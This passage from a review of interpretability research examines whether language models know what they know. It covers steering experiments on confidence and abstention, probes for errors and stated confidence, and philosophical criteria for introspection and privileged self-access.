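More recent experiments have tested confidence in particular answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. To build a steering direction, they took 50 questions the model had answered correctly and subtracted its average activations on the 25 low-confidence questions from those on the 25 high-confidence ones. They then used it to steer the model at the last token of the prompt on 500 other questions.

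| Steering | Abstained | Answered correctly | Answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 66.5% | about 20% | about 14% |
| None | 28.2% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Strongest towards high confidence | 7.0% | about 50% | about 43% |

The added vector was at most 6% as long as the activation vector, far smaller than in the Gemma 2 refusal experiment. Adding and subtracting the same direction also had opposite effects, which would be unlikely if the vector were only disrupting the model in general.

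It is less clear that the direction represents confidence. The researchers defined confidence here as the probability of the best real answer minus the probability of abstaining. The model was therefore closer to abstaining on low-confidence questions, so the direction may partly represent a tendency to abstain.

The mediation analysis has the same weakness. It estimates that 67% of the steering effect passed through a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers. But the model always picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when the fifth option, abstaining, has the highest probability. A change in these probabilities is almost the same as a change in abstention, so the analysis doesn't identify an earlier confidence signal that caused the model to abstain more or less often.

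Measuring confidence before the model is able to abstain avoids this problem. The probability GPT-4o gave its chosen answer in a version without the fifth option predicted later abstention much better than question difficulty did, though this evidence is correlational. In Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Information about correctness beyond the two measures of confidence predicted abstention at close to chance (AUROC 0.51). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that abstention depends on confidence, not on privileged access to whether an answer is correct.

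The models also responded to explicit instructions, though not very accurately. The researchers told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold of T%. Leaving out a small effect of question difficulty, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

At 80% confidence, T is about 46, so the model abstained on half of these questions even though the instructions clearly called for an answer. Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained under the original wording unless the threshold was very high, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a prompt that worked well.

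### Confidence the model states

A model can also report its confidence in words or numbers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with its own answer, followed by a line break and instructions to rate its confidence. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, while steering just before the rating was most effective in layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model evaluates its answer at the line break and retrieves the result when it gives the rating. At the line break it hasn't yet processed the instructions, so the evaluation doesn't depend on them.

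To test whether the model acts on the signal, researchers moved activations between questions. When they replaced a high-confidence question's activation at the line break with one from a low-confidence question, the model's stated confidence fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the activation carried information about confidence as well as about the particular answer.

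In the experiment, linear probes could read confidence and correctness from the token after the line break, but steering there didn't change the rating, so the model apparently didn't use the information there.

The last token before the answer, where a probe for advance knowledge would read, had no detectable causal role either. Probes at that token could partly predict the confidence the model later stated, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of about 0.2, compared with about 0.75 at the line break. But steering the token's activation, replacing it with an average or restoring the original affected the confidence rating no more than doing the same at a control token. In the abstention experiment, steering the same model just before its answer had a large effect. A signal can therefore affect one behaviour and not another, so researchers have to specify which behaviour a causal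 test is about.

In the follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma whether its answers were correct. It endorsed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. When the researchers corrupted the answer's activations, restoring the activation at the line break recovered some of the model's ability to detect errors. The model evidently uses this signal to judge a finished answer, but the signal comes too late to show that the model knows in advance whether it will be right.

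Other results suggest that models make poor use of the information in their activations when stating their confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one linear probe to predict how often Qwen2.5 7B would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both worked, but their weights had a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Almost perpendicular weights don't prove that the signals are unrelated, because probes can assign very different weights to overlapping information. The directions between the average activations for high and low cases were somewhat more alike, with a similarity of up to 0.26.

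Miao and Ungar's steering experiment provides more direct evidence that researchers can change a model's stated confidence separately from its knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, average stated confidence was 48% without steering, 18% with strong negative steering and 88% with strong positive steering. The model was only rating its confidence, not answering the questions, so its knowledge of the answers presumably stayed the same. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each rating, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. This procedure added a link between the accuracy signal and stated confidence that was largely missing in the model itself.

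### An error signal that doesn't repair reasoning

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) report a strong signal of errors that the model doesn't seem able to use. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of written solutions to maths problems. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe predicted whether a solution was wrong with an AUROC of 0.95. But the model's stated confidence was almost the same for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for correct ones (4.87).

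They then tried to use the signal to improve the model's answers. The table shows accuracy before and after each intervention. For the choice among 12 solutions, the "before" figure is the accuracy of choosing at random.

| Intervention | 3B: before | 3B: after | 7B: before | 7B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the error direction | 53% | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| Reverse it and make it seven times as strong | 53% | 47% | 60% | 64% |
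| Choose the solution with the best probe score out of 12 | 56% | 62% | 72% | 70% |
| Ask the model to revise every solution | 60% | 57% | 70% | 67% |
| Replace activations with those from a correct solution | 65% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| Subtract half of the error direction, on problems with mixed results | 65% | 65% | 33% | 47% |

Most of the changes were small or harmful. Choosing the most common answer among the 12 solutions gave both models 75% accuracy, which was better than using the probe. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal.

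The last row doesn't fit this conclusion well, because subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy by 14 percentage points. However, the 7B percentages in that experiment are consistent with a test of only 15 problems. If so, the gain is two more correct answers, which is weak evidence of an effect.

The failed replacements are also weak evidence against a causal role. Mixing the original activations equally with those from a correct solution reduced the 3B model's accuracy to zero, mostly because its output became incoherent. Activations from another solution contain information about that solution's progress and preceding text, so inserting them can disrupt the output whether or not the error signal has a causal role.

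These experiments test only whether the signal can repair a solution. A model could use a sign of error to hedge, stop or ask for help even if it can't find the right answer. Testing that would require changing the error signal and measuring those behaviours. The results also concern multi-step reasoning, where an error can arise in many places, so they don't show that models fail to use signals about factual recall.

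### A causal test for single facts

Tamoyan and colleagues' probe for single facts needs a separate test. In their prompts, the model completes a sentence, so it has little opportunity to refuse. Researchers could instead train the probe on a chat model's activations and steer the model along the probe's direction w while it answers questions.

The direction would probably overlap with entity familiarity, which already affects refusals. If d is the familiarity direction, with a length of 1, researchers can remove the overlap:

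new w = w − (w·d)d.

Suppose the model knows who directed *Inception* but not which country produced it. Steering towards "forgotten" along the new direction should make the model more likely to decline the question about the director, and ablating the direction should make it less likely to decline the question about the country. Random autoencoder features of equal length would control for general disruption. Researchers would also need to check that the model still names the director when forced to answer, since the intervention may have damaged recall itself.

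### What self-knowledge could require

Whether any of these signals counts as self-knowledge depends partly on what the term means. Self-knowledge has at least four possible requirements, and testing each one takes a different kind of experiment.

| Possible requirement | Relevant experiment |
|---|---|
| The model has information about its own state | Probes that beat baselines for question difficulty and entity familiarity |
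| Outsiders don't have that information | Self-probes compared with external probes, or a model's predictions about itself compared with another model's |
| The information affects behaviour | Steering and ablation, with refusals or other decisions as the outcome |
| The model can report the information | Changing an internal state and asking the model about it |

The second requirement comes from the philosophical idea of privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as an example, since you can tell you are hungry without observing your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from signs. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection must give a model more reliable information about itself than an outsider could get with the same or less computation.

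One study tested this with sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more or less random. Four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a deliberately crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it for them. They apparently based their answers on the style of the text, which any reader can see.

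*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes other evidence on privileged access, which is mixed. In one experiment, a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. For factual recall, self-probes have a small advantage on questions where models disagree. This is evidence that some information is specific to one model, but it doesn't show that the model can use that information.

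It is also debatable who counts as an outsider. A researcher with access to the activations can read any decodable signal, but someone who sees only the model's text can't. If outsiders include the researcher, every successful probe is evidence that the information isn't fully private.

A model's reports about itself need a causal test too, because a model can describe itself accurately just by repeating its training data. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Song and colleagues object that this is too permissive, because someone who reads a thermometer and correctly reports a fever meets the definition without introspecting.

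*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses stricter criteria. The causal link must not pass through text the model has already written, and the model must represent that it is in a certain state before reporting it. Lindsey added directions for particular concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed an unusual thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have revealed it. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment doesn't directly show the internal representation that the last criterion requires.

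The most permissive view is that an internal signal is enough for self-knowledge, even if the model doesn't act on it. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that their entity features may be a form of self-knowledge because they represent what the model can recall, although they caution that this may not extend beyond factual recall. One argument for this view is that people keep their knowledge when they aren't using it, just as someone who is asleep still knows their address.

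The usual reply is that the sleeper could use the address after waking up, while a signal that isn't used in any later computation can never affect the model's behaviour. On this view, self-knowledge must be able to guide behaviour, but it may not need words. Lindsey points out that people who can't speak or write can presumably still introspect. Researchers also study confidence in animals by letting them skip a difficult test, and skipping a test is closer to a model's decision to abstain than to a verbal report.

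Requiring a model to report what it knows is easier to defend on practical grounds. Most users see only what a model writes, so an internal sign of ignorance helps them only if it leads to a warning or a refusal. This is a reason to want such reports, but it doesn't settle whether a model that can't give them lacks self-knowledge.

The base version of Gemma 2 2B already had features for known and unknown entities before Google fine-tuned the chat version to refuse. Whether this counts as self-knowledge depends on the definition. The base model had a limited form of it if an internal signal is enough, but if the signal has to affect whether the model answers, the model may have gained self-knowledge only when fine-tuning connected the existing features to refusals.
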